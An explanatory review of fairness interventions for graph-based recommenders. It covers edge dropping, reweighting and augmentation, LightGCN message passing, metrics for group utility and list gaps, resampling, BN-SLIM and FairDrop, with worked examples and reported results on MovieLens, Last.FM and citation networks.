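# Edge dropping, reweighting and augmentation as fairness interventions in graph-based collaborative filtering

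## How recommenders use the user–item graph, and how group disparity is measured

A recommender system chooses a short list of films, songs, products or jobs for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Many use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the recorded preferences of all users and needs no description of the items. For example, if two people have bought many of the same books, the books that only one of them has bought are good candidates for the other.

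These records form a network, with users on one side, items on the other and an edge for each interaction. Graph-based recommenders compute directly on that network, and *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System* (2026) still counts them among the most widely used collaborative filtering models. These models often serve some groups better than others. Researchers usually compare users by gender or age, mostly because public datasets record little else about them.

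Some fairness interventions edit the user–item graph by removing recorded interactions (edge dropping), changing how much each one counts (edge reweighting), or adding interactions that nobody recorded (edge addition, which many papers call augmentation). These methods aim to make recommendations more balanced by making the graph more balanced. Whether this works depends on how the recommender uses the graph and how balance is defined.

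### From interactions to scores

Let R be a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, a 1 wherever the user has clicked, bought, played or rated the item, and a 0 everywhere else. A 0 doesn't mean dislike, since the user may never have come across the item. The user–item graph holds the same information, and its adjacency matrix A is a square table with a row and a column for every user and every item. No edge joins two users or two items, so A has R in one corner, its transpose Rᵀ in the opposite corner, and zeros in the rest:

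A = [ 0  R ; Rᵀ  0 ]

Dropping an edge turns a 1 in A into a 0. Adding an edge does the reverse, and reweighting replaces the 1 with another number.

Most collaborative filtering models give each user and each item a vector, a list of numbers (often 64) that training adjusts. Matrix factorisation, which makes no explicit use of the graph, scores a user and an item by the dot product of their vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Graph models add a step before scoring, called message passing, that recomputes each node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours.

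He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, pared message passing down to a weighted sum. They took an earlier graph model, stripped out its learned transformations and nonlinear functions, and found that recall (the share of a user's held-out items that reach the list) rose by about 16.5 per cent on average across three datasets. LightGCN has since become the usual backbone for fairness experiments, the model to which researchers apply their method. Its propagation step for a user u is

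eᵤ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ eᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ / √(dᵤ·dᵢ), summed over the items i that u has interacted with.

Here eᵤ⁽ˡ⁾ is the user's vector after l rounds, dᵤ is the user's degree (how many items the user has interacted with) and dᵢ is the item's degree (how many users have interacted with it). Item vectors follow the same rule with users and items swapped. Each edge has weight 1/√(dᵤ·dᵢ). For a user with 4 interactions, the vector of an item with 10 users has a weight of about 0.16, and that of an item with 1,000 users has a weight of about 0.016. This scaling keeps the vectors from growing with each round. It also affects how popular items fare, which some reweighting methods target.

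After one round a user's vector is a blend of item vectors. After two rounds it is a blend of the vectors of users who share items with her. He and colleagues worked out how strongly one user v pulls on another user u in this way:

c(v→u) = 1/√(dᵤ·dᵥ) × Σ 1/dᵢ, summed over the items i that u and v share.

Sharing more items strengthens the pull, and a shared item with few users counts for more than one that everybody has seen. LightGCN runs L rounds, commonly three, and then averages all the versions, the starting vector included:

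eᵤ = (eᵤ⁽⁰⁾ + eᵤ⁽¹⁾ + … + eᵤ⁽ᴸ⁾) / (L + 1)

The score ŷᵤᵢ is the dot product of the averaged user and item vectors. The system recommends the k highest-scoring items that the user has not interacted with.

Only the starting vectors are trainable. Training adjusts them with Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), a loss that Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, devised for data such as clicks and purchases. For each recorded interaction between u and i, the procedure picks an item j that u has not interacted with, and the loss is high unless i outscores j:

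Loss = −Σ ln σ(ŷᵤᵢ − ŷᵤⱼ) + λ‖E⁽⁰⁾‖²

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the last term keeps the starting vectors E⁽⁰⁾ small.

An edge is therefore both a route for messages and a training pair in which i should outrank j. An edit can change one role without changing the other, which is why the timing of the edit matters so much.

### Before training, during training, or on a frozen model

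The simplest approach is to edit the graph, then train on the result. The edit normally changes both the messages and the training examples, and the starting vectors adapt to it during training. Even a model that never uses the graph for message passing can learn from the altered data. However, each edit requires a new training run, and whoever picks the edges has to guess how they will affect the trained model. Such methods were rare until recently. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023), a systematic survey, covered 47 papers up to October 2022 and found only three that altered the data before training.

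Other methods edit the graph during training, re-estimating which edges to cut or add as the vectors change. In these methods, the edges used for message passing often differ from the interactions used in the loss. For example, the model in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) passes messages over a pruned graph, while one part of its loss still rewards it for ranking the original interactions correctly.

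The remaining option is to keep a trained model's parameters fixed and change only the graph it uses to produce recommendations. Medda, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) do this in *GNNUERS*. They recalculate the degrees on the edited graph, so deleting one edge also changes the weight of every other edge at its two ends. Because the model is not retrained, the effect of an edit is quick to check and easy to attribute. But the starting vectors still carry whatever the model learned from the unedited graph.

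The usual labels, pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, fit these cases badly. *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) describes edge addition on a frozen model as post-processing because it comes after training. The 2023 survey classifies data augmentation as pre-processing because it alters the input. Stating whether the model is frozen avoids this confusion.

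An experiment in *How Does Message Passing Improve Collaborative Filtering?* (Ju, Shiao et al., 2024) suggests that a trained recommender still depends on the graph enough for edits to affect its recommendations without retraining. Ju and colleagues trained LightGCN as usual, then switched off message passing when making recommendations. Recall fell by between 13 and 30 per cent across three datasets. A model trained without any message passing lost less than 5 per cent, so the larger fall comes from taking the graph away from a model that had learned to depend on it. The experiment removed message passing entirely, so it doesn't show what happens when 1 per cent of the edges change. Ju and colleagues also found that message passing helps users with few interactions more than it helps heavy users, which matters for group comparisons because groups often differ in how active they are.

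Some graph models use the graph only during training, so editing it once the model is frozen does not change their recommendations. Boratto and colleagues examined eleven graph models and classed nine as editable after training.

### Three edits to one film

The three kinds of edit behave differently even when they hit the same target. Suppose ten people, nine men and one woman, have interacted with a film, and each has four interactions in all. Every edge to the film has weight 1/√(4 × 10), or about 0.158, so the film's next vector combines ten equally weighted messages, one of them from the woman. Now suppose someone wants women to supply a quarter.

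Dropping six of the men's edges achieves this, since one message in four is then hers. Tripling the weight of her edge also achieves it, by giving her 3 parts in 12. Adding edges from two more women has the same effect, giving women 3 messages in 12, provided each added woman has four interactions, counting the added one.

| Edit | Messages into the film | Women's share | Men's combined pull on the original woman |
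|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 at 0.158 | 1/10 | 0.225 |
| Drop six men's edges | 4 at 0.250 | 1/4 | 0.188 |
| Triple the woman's edge | 9 at 0.158 and 1 at 0.474 | 1/4 | 0.675 |
| Add two women | 12 at 0.144 | 1/4 | 0.188 |

The last column applies the two-round coefficient of He and colleagues to this one film and adds up the men.

Dropping removes six true records of men watching the film. Each of these men now has three interactions instead of four, so each of their remaining edges gains about 15 per cent in weight. The film now resembles a niche title because only four people are still connected to it, and the weight of each of their edges to it rises from 0.158 to 0.250. Unless the system keeps the original records for filtering, it may also recommend the film to the six men who have already seen it.

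Tripling the edge's weight discards no interactions and invents none. But the women's quarter share still comes from one person, and if her taste is unusual, the film's vector moves towards a taste that few other women have. The table also shows a side effect. The adjacency matrix is symmetric, so a heavier edge carries more in both directions, and the woman now takes in three times as much from the film and, through it, from the nine men. A one-way weight would avoid this but make the matrix asymmetric. The quarter share also depends on the degrees still counting edges. If the programmer recomputes them from the weights, the film's degree becomes 12 and the woman's becomes 6, and her share comes to only 21 per cent.

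Adding edges changes each existing weight only slightly. Each of the original ten messages loses about 9 per cent of its weight, and the real interactions of the two newcomers lose about 13 per cent of theirs. The main drawback is that adding edges can make the data less accurate. If the two women would have liked the film, the edit fills in a missing record. Otherwise, it moves their profiles towards something they don't want, and if the edit is made before training, the model is also trained to rank that film highly for them.

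These figures describe only message passing, so they apply unchanged to a frozen model, but retraining would also change the vectors. With a quarter of the messages, women's lists might improve, get worse or hardly change, and finding out which requires a measure of results.

### The utility gap

To judge a recommender, researchers hide part of each user's history from it and check how many of the hidden items turn up in the user's list. The commonest score is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which gives more credit for hidden items near the top. For click data, a hit at rank r earns 1/log₂(r + 1), and NDCG divides the total by the highest total that any ordering could have earned:

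NDCG = (sum of 1/log₂(r + 1) over the hits) / (the same sum for an ideal list)

If a user's two hidden films appear at ranks 1 and 4, the hits earn 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. An ideal list would put them at ranks 1 and 2 and earn 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.43 / 1.63 = 0.88. Papers write NDCG@10 when the list has ten places.

The utility gap is the difference between the average scores of two groups G₀ and G₁:

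ΔNDCG = | average NDCG over G₀ − average NDCG over G₁ |

Some studies measure disparity the same way but use recall or precision instead of NDCG. In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026), an unmodified LightGCN on MovieLens scored 0.0606 for men and 0.0587 for women, a gap of 0.0019, or about 3 per cent of the men's score.

The gap between two groups' scores shrinks when the worse-served group gains, but it also shrinks when the better-served group loses and nobody gains, which is known as levelling down. Publishing both groups' scores before and after the edit shows which of these happened. The *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* survey lists a measure of this sort, the change in each group's utility relative to the original model, but far fewer papers in the survey use it than use the plain gap.

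Methods that search for edges by gradient descent run into a technical obstacle here. NDCG depends on sorting, and a tiny change in a score usually leaves the order as it was, so there is no slope to follow. Medda and colleagues replace the rank of item i with a smooth estimate,

zᵢ = 1 + Σ σ((rⱼ − rᵢ)/γ), summed over all other items j,

where r is an item's score and γ is a constant that they set to 0.1. Every item that scores well above i adds nearly 1 to the estimate, and every item well below adds nearly 0. They use this version only to steer the search, and report results with the true NDCG.

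### The list gap

The list gap measures whether the two groups receive the same items, regardless of the quality of their lists. It has two versions. The first, which many papers call demographic parity (DP), covers everything the system recommends. The second, usually called equal opportunity or equality of opportunity (EO), covers only correct recommendations, which are those that match the user's hidden items.

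Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Data Augmentation*, compute both with a normalised difference. Let c₀(v) and c₁(v) be the numbers of users in the two groups whose top-k list contains item v, and let N be the number of items:

DP = (1/N) Σ |c₀(v) − c₁(v)| / (c₀(v) + c₁(v))

For EO, a user counts only if v is also among that user's test items. Lower values mean a smaller gap. Because the formula uses raw head counts, unequal group sizes affect the score. Men make up 71.7 per cent of MovieLens-1M users. A film that reaches exactly the same proportion of men and women therefore scores 0.434, because more than twice as many men as women receive it. Rare items also distort the result. A film that appears in only one user's list scores 1, the maximum, and the formula is undefined for a film that appears in no list. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations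 Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) points out much the same weakness in a related per-item ratio.

Xu and colleagues use rates where Chen and colleagues use counts. They take the fraction of each group whose list contains v, do this for every item, and compare the resulting profiles P and Q by their Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far each profile lies from their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

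JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(v) log(P(v)/M(v)) + ½ Σ Q(v) log(Q(v)/M(v))

Identical profiles give a divergence of 0, and the maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms. The rates cover all recommended items for DP and only the correct ones for EO. Group size no longer affects the result. However, the divergence is defined for profiles that add up to 1, while the EO rates add up to the average number of hits per user. Rescaling them to 1 discards that average. If women received half as many hits as men, spread over the same films in the same proportions, the rescaled gap would be zero, even though the utility gap could be large. A low EO value on this formula is therefore weak evidence that two groups get equally accurate recommendations.

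The two formulas also produce numbers on different scales. On MovieLens with ten-item lists, Xu and colleagues report a DP of 0.292 and an EO of 0.361 for LightGCN, while Chen and colleagues report 0.639 and 0.703 for GCCF, another graph model. The models and data preparation also differ, but the difference in scale alone would make it invalid to subtract one set of figures from the other.

Medda and colleagues and Boratto and colleagues also use the term "demographic parity", but they mean equal NDCG across groups, which is a utility gap of zero. A method can do well on one kind of demographic parity and badly on the other. The terms "utility gap" and "list gap" distinguish the two.

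Which gap should matter depends on whether one trusts the data. Vassøy and colleagues give the example of career recommendation, where past records reflect occupations that were more segregated by gender than they are today. Someone who thinks these records understate what women want has a reason to make men's and women's lists more alike. Where differences in taste are real and stable, it may make more sense to accept different lists and require them to be equally good. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DP treats every difference between the lists as unfair, including differences that users would choose for themselves. EO is less strict because it considers only items that users went on to pick, although those picks depend partly on what they were shown.

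The field has no standard metric for how much ranked lists differ between groups, as Vassøy and colleagues point out. Some researchers instead test whether a classifier can predict a user's gender from the user's vector. Vassøy and colleagues compared such tests with the recommendations themselves. They found that training a model to hide gender in its vectors made the lists more similar, but the classifier's success rate poorly predicted which of several models had more similar lists.

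### The common datasets

Few public datasets record anything about users beyond their behaviour, so fairness studies often reuse the same ones. MovieLens is the most widely used, according to the *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* survey. Fairness researchers favour the MovieLens-1M version, which holds about a million film ratings along with each user's gender, age and occupation. Datasets of listening records from the music service Last.FM rank second, but there are several of them under that name and they have little in common.

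| Dataset, and who used it | Users | Items | Interactions | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, Medda and colleagues | 6,040 | 3,706 | 1,000,209 | 28.3% |
| MovieLens-1M, Chen and colleagues | 6,040 | 3,952 | 513,112 (training part) | not stated |
| Last.FM-1K, Medda and colleagues | 268 | 51,609 | 200,586 | 42.2% |
| Last.FM-1M, Boratto and colleagues | 4,546 | 12,492 | 1,082,132 | 21.5% |
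| LastFM-360K, Chen and colleagues | 139,371 | 60,081 | 4,017,311 (training part) | not stated |
| LastFM-360K, Xu and colleagues | 48,386 | 21,711 | 2,045,305 | not stated |

Studies that use the same named dataset can still have different graphs and user groups. Chen and colleagues keep only MovieLens ratings above 3 as signs of interest, which removes a good part of the edges before they apply any fairness method. The two versions of LastFM-360K differ almost threefold in their number of users. Age groups depend on the cutoff the researcher chooses. Older users make up 43.4 per cent of MovieLens-1M in Medda and colleagues' study, while the smaller age group makes up 23.6 per cent in Vassøy and colleagues' study.

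The groups also differ in how active their members are. In the MovieLens graph that Medda and colleagues used, women average 101.8 interactions and men 122.7, so a method that favours less active users will tend to favour women without using gender. In their Last.FM-1K data, age separates heavy from light users, with an average of 657.5 interactions for the older group and 428.0 for the younger. That dataset has only 268 people, so a few unusual listeners can noticeably move a group's average.

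Recommending films and songs is also fairly low-stakes. The *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* survey argues that job recommendation would show the harm of unequal treatment far better, since steering women towards low-paid careers does more damage than steering them towards a particular kind of film. Job data remain scarce, in large part because privacy concerns make companies less willing or able to publish them.

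## Removing interactions from the larger group

The simplest way to balance a user–item graph is to randomly delete interactions from the group that has more until both groups have the same number, then train on the rest. This method doesn't require searching for harmful edges, and it works with any recommender because it changes only the training data.

The usual justification for removing interactions from the larger group is that training fits a model best to the people who supply most of its data. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, worried that a model trained on few women would underestimate women's preferences. *The demographics of cool popularity and recommender performance for different groups*, an early study of the problem, found that several algorithms were more accurate for the dominant demographic groups. If the imbalance in data causes this disparity, equalizing the amount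 of data from each group should remove it.

"Amount" could mean users or interactions, and the choice makes a large difference. MovieLens-1M has about 4,330 men and 1,710 women, and the men's histories are about a fifth longer on average, according to Medda and colleagues' figures. Deleting 2,620 men at random would equalise the number of users, but the remaining men would still supply 55 per cent of the interactions. The deleted men would also have no trained vectors, though a real service would still have to recommend films to them. Removing interactions from every man's history until the two groups' totals match would avoid that problem, but it would delete two-thirds of the men's interactions, or half the training set. The average man would then have about 40 films, far fewer than the average woman.

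### Resampling by gender and age

In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) compared recommendation quality across demographic groups on MovieLens-1M and two Last.FM datasets. They then randomly sampled the data without replacement to give each gender equal weight in the training set. After retraining, they compared the groups' average NDCG@10 on charts and found smaller gaps between men and women.

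The most detailed before-and-after figures come from a later reproduction by Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022), *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*. They collected 15 methods for treating users more fairly and got 8 of them to run. They tested each on MovieLens-1M and Last.FM-1K, holding back 20 per cent of every user's interactions for testing. For resampling, they used the same kinds of model as Ekstrand and colleagues. UserKNN recommends what the most similar users liked, ItemKNN recommends items similar to those already in the user's history, and TopPopular recommends the most popular items to everyone. None of these uses message passing, but resampling still changes the data they learn from. A fourth model, FunkSVD, scored only 0.018 on MovieLens, too low for its gaps between user groups to mean much.

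Boratto and colleagues report the overall NDCG and the utility gap. Together with the groups' shares of users, these give each group's own score. The men's score is the overall score plus the women's share times the gap, and the women's score is the men's score minus the gap. For gender on MovieLens, this gives:

| Model | Overall NDCG | Utility gap | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 0.140 → 0.134 | 0.038 → 0.030 | 0.151 → 0.142 | 0.113 → 0.112 |
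| UserKNN | 0.137 → 0.131 | 0.031 → 0.024 | 0.146 → 0.138 | 0.115 → 0.114 |
| TopPopular | 0.110 → 0.104 | 0.035 → 0.030 | 0.120 → 0.112 | 0.085 → 0.082 |

The last two columns could be off by about 0.001 because the published figures are rounded, but the pattern is still clear. Resampling narrowed the gaps by 14 to 23 per cent, but only because the men's lists got worse. The women's lists did not improve, so this is levelling down. More than three-quarters of each gap remained after balancing, which suggests that unequal quantities of data explain only a modest part of the disparity.

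It isn't surprising that the women didn't benefit, since deleting men's records adds no information about women. Deletion could still help them indirectly, for example if ItemKNN had been learning which films go together mainly from men's viewing, but there is little sign of that in these results. One result for age is more encouraging. With UserKNN on MovieLens, the gap between younger and older users fell from 0.028 to 0.023 while overall NDCG stayed at 0.137, so older users must have gained a little (roughly 0.003).

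Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, give a more general reason to be wary of this approach. In most settings, one user's good recommendations take nothing away from anyone else's. Ekstrand and Pera therefore treat the gap as a symptom of failing to serve some users well, and they would rather find out why a group gets poor recommendations and fix that. For instance, if a music service does badly in one region because its song metadata there is poor, better metadata would help those listeners without hurting others.

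### Balanced neighbourhoods

An alternative is to keep every interaction and limit how much each user's recommendations depend on one group. The 2017 workshop paper *Balanced Neighborhoods for Fairness-Aware Collaborative Recommendation* introduced this idea. Burke, Sonboli and Ordonez-Gauger (2018) extended it to neighbourhoods of items as well as users in *Balanced Neighborhoods for Multi-sided Fairness in Recommendation*.

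Their method modifies SLIM, the sparse linear method. Older neighbourhood methods pick a user's neighbours with a fixed similarity formula, whereas SLIM learns the neighbourhood from the data, as *Trust your neighbors* (2021) explains. The original version learns weights between items. The version that matters here learns a weight wᵤᵥ for each pair of users and predicts u's interest in item i by adding up the other users' interactions with it:

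ŷᵤᵢ = Σ wᵤᵥ · rᵥᵢ, summed over all other users v.

These weights form a network between users. They do much the same job as LightGCN's two-round coefficient c(v→u), except that SLIM learns them directly and LightGCN's coefficient follows from the degrees. The balanced version, BN-SLIM, adds a penalty to the training loss:

Loss = ½‖R − WR‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + (λ₂/2)‖W‖² + (λ₃/2) Σᵤ (Σᵥ pᵥwᵤᵥ)²

The first term measures how badly the weights reconstruct the known interactions. The next two push most weights to zero and keep the rest small. In the last term, pᵥ is +1 if v belongs to the protected group and −1 otherwise, so the inner sum is the total weight on protected neighbours minus the total weight on other neighbours. Weights cannot be negative, and a user cannot be their own neighbour.

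Suppose a woman has three male neighbours with weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 and one female neighbour with weight 0.1. The male and female totals differ by 0.6, and the square of that is 0.36. Training can shrink the difference by lowering the men's weights or by giving more weight to women, including women whose tastes are less like hers. Either change reduces accuracy if the men's tastes were good predictors of hers. The penalty also favours equal totals whatever the size of the groups. On MovieLens, an average woman would need about two and a half times the weight of an average man in everybody's neighbourhood, including men's.

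Burke and colleagues reported fairer outcomes with minimal loss in ranking quality. However, on MovieLens they measured whether the protected group was recommended as many films of a desired genre as the other group, which is closer to a list gap than a utility gap. Boratto and colleagues measured the utility gap in their reproduction, and the results were poor. The group scores below are calculated as before.

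| Dataset and grouping | Overall NDCG | Better-served group at the start | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, gender | 0.084 → 0.084 | Men: 0.090 → 0.092 | Women: 0.068 → 0.064 |
| MovieLens-1M, age | 0.084 → 0.048 | Younger: 0.094 → 0.054 | Older: 0.072 → 0.040 |
| Last.FM-1K, gender | 0.348 → 0.301 | Women: 0.422 → 0.259 | Men: 0.294 → 0.331 |
| Last.FM-1K, age | 0.348 → 0.207 | Older: 0.386 → 0.291 | Younger: 0.321 → 0.146 |

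The gap widened for gender on MovieLens and more than doubled for age on Last.FM. For age on MovieLens, it fell from 0.022 to 0.014, but both groups lost over 40 per cent of their NDCG, and the gap grew from 26 to 29 per cent of overall NDCG. For gender on Last.FM, men gained 13 per cent and women lost 39 per cent, so the penalty reversed the gap and left men ahead.

These figures may understate how well the idea can work. The starting model was weak, since the unmodified user-based SLIM scored 0.084 on MovieLens, below the 0.110 for TopPopular, which recommends the same films to everyone. A smaller λ₃ might also have avoided some of the damage. But DARELab's *Fair Neighbors* reaches a similar view of BN-SLIM, finding that it is slow to train and that its rigid balancing often reduces accuracy. It proposes a faster way to compute BN-SLIM, and a second algorithm that controls which neighbour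 weights become zero to bring out links between demographic groups. It reports that both are effective compared with BN-SLIM.

### Group size and who is better served

Both methods treat the larger group as the one with the advantage. This is true of the recommended lists on MovieLens-1M. On Last.FM-1K, however, *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) lists women and older users as the better-served groups, and each makes up only 42.2 per cent of users. The table below combines these findings with Medda and colleagues' group statistics. In its last two columns, the better-served group comes first.

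| Dataset | Better-served group | Share of users | Share of interactions | Average history | Spread of taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Men | 71.7% | 75% | 122.7 vs 101.8 | 0.12 vs 0.12 |
| MovieLens-1M | Younger | 56.6% | 61% | 124.9 vs 106.1 | 0.11 vs 0.12 |
| Last.FM-1K | Women | 42.2% | 40% | 496.7 vs 545.3 | 0.15 vs 0.23 |
| Last.FM-1K | Older | 42.2% | 53% | 657.5 vs 428.0 | 0.22 vs 0.18 |

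A group's share of interactions is its share of users multiplied by the average length of a user's history. The spread of taste is a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same value. Here it measures how much a group's members differ in the popularity of the items they choose.

Women on Last.FM are the clearest counterexample, because they are fewer and have shorter histories than men but still get better recommendations. In the 2022 reproduction, all ten untreated models favoured women, seven by a statistically significant margin. A rule that equalised interactions there would take data from the group that already gets worse recommendations. It would delete about a third of the men's edges, cutting the average man's history from 545 artists to about 360 and raising women's share of the interactions from 40 to 50 per cent. This would leave less evidence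 of each man's tastes, and in a graph model women would supply more of the messages into many artists' vectors.

The reproduction only partly supports the prediction that this widens the gap. With TopPopular, resampling widened it from 0.085 to 0.102, and nearly all the benefit went to women. That makes sense, because women's favourites rank higher by popularity when fewer of men's choices count. But the gap narrowed slightly with ItemKNN (0.127 to 0.116) and UserKNN (0.110 to 0.106). With only 268 users, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

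Another difficulty is that the larger group depends on what one counts. On Last.FM, younger listeners are more numerous, but older listeners supply more interactions. Balancing the number of users would therefore mean deleting younger listeners' data, and balancing interactions would mean deleting older listeners'. When Boratto and colleagues resampled by age, the age gap widened with ItemKNN, UserKNN and TopPopular, although most age gaps in this dataset weren't statistically significant before resampling.

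Stronger evidence comes from a different task on MovieLens, which has 6,040 users. Boratto and colleagues also tested how well models predict star ratings, measured by root mean squared error (roughly, the size of a typical miss). Older users have smaller errors than younger users, even though they are the smaller group and get worse top-ten lists. Resampling by age widened the gap in all four models tested, by 0.003 to 0.005 on gaps of 0.039 to 0.051. Resampling by gender, where the larger group had the smaller errors, narrowed the gap in all four models, though overall error rose each time. So resampling narrowed the gap only when the larger group had the smaller errors.

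### Users, histories and tastes

Ekstrand and colleagues found in 2018 that differences in quality only sometimes tracked group size. The term "more data" often lumps together at least three things that might matter, and deleting interactions at random affects them differently.

The number of users matters because collaborative filtering relies on people with similar tastes. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated and extended the 2018 study and found better recommendations for users from countries with more representation in the data. This is consistent with a benefit from group size, but people from one country may also share local artists and a language, so the result could partly reflect similar tastes. A larger group helps its members only to the extent that they like the same things,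 so a man with unusual taste may gain little from data on 4,000 other men.

A user with 500 recorded artists gives the model more data than a user with 50, whatever the size of their group. Neophytou and colleagues found that total usage strongly predicted recommendation quality and varied across demographic groups. In the table above, the better-served group has the longer average history in three of the four comparisons and more users in two. Four comparisons from two datasets are weak evidence, but they favour history length over group size as the explanation for better recommendations.

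History length also affects the test. If 20 per cent of each history is hidden for testing, the average MovieLens man has about 35 hidden films and the average woman about 29. Random recommendations would include the men's hidden films about a fifth more often. NDCG@10 doesn't correct for this once a user has ten or more hidden films, because the ideal top ten is already full. Resampling removes films only from the men's training data, not their hidden films, so it can't remove this part of the gap. This may help explain why so much of the gap remained on MovieLens, even with TopPopular, which doesn't use a person's history to infer their tastes.

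Consistency of taste could explain why women on Last.FM are better served, although they are neither the larger group nor the one with longer histories. Women differ less from one another than men do in the popularity of the artists they listen to (0.15 against 0.23), so data from other women may better predict what each woman likes. This is a narrow measure of taste, since two people can both prefer obscure artists and have none in common. The explanation also fails for age in the same dataset, where older listeners are more varied than younger ones but still better served. Older listeners' histories are over 50 per cent longer, which may outweigh the variety.

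Resampling until the groups' total interactions match can change both the number of people and the length of their histories, so if the gap shrinks, the result doesn't show which change was responsible. Other tests could separate these causes. Removing randomly chosen men, along with all their interactions, changes the number of men but leaves the remaining histories intact. Trimming only the longest histories until the averages match changes history length but not the number of people. Comparing men and women with equally long histories would show how much of the gap taste could explain, without deleting anything.

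## Dropping or reweighting edges between similar people in social networks

Resampling deletes edges according to one user's group. A more selective rule from research on social networks uses the groups of the people at both ends of an edge and preferentially deletes edges within a group. The rule is based on homophily, the tendency of similar people to link to one another.

*FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) treats homophily as the way bias enters. Its main task is link prediction, estimating which missing edges in a network are likely to exist or form, which social networks use to suggest new contacts. If most of a woman's contacts are women, message passing builds her vector mainly from women's vectors. The model then scores other women highly for her, and its suggestions make her network even more female. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives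 a toy example in which two groups start with the same distribution of features and message passing alone separates their vectors, because most edges run within groups.

### How FairDrop picks edges

FairDrop makes a new random copy of the network for every training round, in three steps:

1. Mark each edge with a 1 if it joins people from different groups and a 0 if it joins people from the same group.
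2. Go through the marks at random, leaving each one alone with probability ½ + δ and flipping it with probability ½ − δ. The parameter δ lies between 0 and ½.
3. Keep the edges whose mark is now 1 and drop the rest.

A cross-group edge therefore survives a round with probability ½ + δ, and a same-group edge with probability ½ − δ. At δ = 0, the rule drops half of all edges at random, regardless of group. At δ = ½, it removes every same-group edge and keeps every cross-group edge. The second step comes from randomised response, a survey technique in which people toss a coin to decide whether to answer a sensitive question honestly, so that no single answer reveals the truth about the person who gave it.

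Spinelli and colleagues set δ to 0.25 in their main experiments. In a network where 80 per cent of edges are same-group, this keeps 20 of every 80 same-group edges and 15 of every 20 cross-group edges, so the same-group share falls to 57 per cent. A typical same-group edge still appears in about 50 of 200 rounds, so the method is much gentler than deleting the edge permanently.

### What FairDrop achieved

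The link-prediction tests used three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, in which nodes are articles and edges are citations. The tests treated an article's topic as the sensitive attribute. They show whether the rule changes predictions but provide little evidence about harm to people, because citations between papers on the same topic don't clearly wrong anyone.

The parity gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the average predicted link probability for same-group pairs and for cross-group pairs. GCN is a standard graph convolutional network, and GAT is a variant that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

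| Network and model | No dropping | Random dropping | FairDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 53.5 | 56.4 | 52.9 |
| Cora, GAT | 54.9 | 53.7 | 48.9 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 42.6 | 44.9 | 42.6 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 42.4 | 42.6 | 42.9 |
| PubMed, GCN | 43.9 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| PubMed, GAT | 42.3 | 43.5 | 37.4 |

With GAT, the gap fell by 6.0 points on Cora and 4.9 on PubMed. With GCN, it fell by only 1.4 points on PubMed and 0.6 on Cora, and the Cora change is well within the variation between runs. On Citeseer, FairDrop did no better than leaving the network unchanged. Most of the gap remained even in the best results.

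On Cora with GCN, FairDrop raised the AUC (the chance that the model scores a real link above a false one) from 88.0 to 90.1 per cent. Random dropping produced the same rise, so the gain comes from dropping edges in general, which reduces overfitting. FairAdj, which learns a fairer adjacency matrix, cut the Cora gap to 32.3 points at its stronger setting, but its AUC fell to 79.0 per cent and training took 41 seconds, against 2 for FairDrop. FairDrop can't easily match that gap by raising δ. On Citeseer, values between 0.2 and 0.3 did not lower AUC, but accuracy dropped substantially beyond a certain point.

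Spinelli and colleagues also tested FairDrop on a network of 4,039 Facebook users, measuring whether a classifier could predict a user's gender from the user's vector. With FairDrop, a neural network was correct 49.9 per cent of the time, no better than random guessing, compared with 58.9 per cent for two rival fairness methods. But given the vectors of both people in a friendship, it identified their genders 99.0 per cent of the time, so the vectors still contained some information about gender. The classifier may have learned to recognise individual users, since each appears in about 44 friendships on average.

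### Same-group edges are not all alike

FairDrop deletes ties between men and ties between women with the same probability, and the parity gap averages the predictions for both kinds of tie. Suppose a model predicts links between two men with probability 0.5, between two women with probability 0.1, and between a man and a woman with probability 0.3. If there are as many pairs of men as pairs of women, the same-gender average is also 0.3, so the parity gap is zero even though the model is five times as likely to link two men as two women.

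Mattos, Lina and Silva made this objection in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) and added that the measure ignores rank, so one type of pair can fill the top of a list without affecting the score. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues confirmed both points in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) after correcting errors in the original code. One of the errors was that the code computed parity from the group of only one person in each pair.

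Spinelli and colleagues also reported a finer measure of the gap that keeps every combination of groups separate. On Cora with GAT, FairDrop raised this finer gap from 90.9 to 94.5 points while lowering the coarse one.

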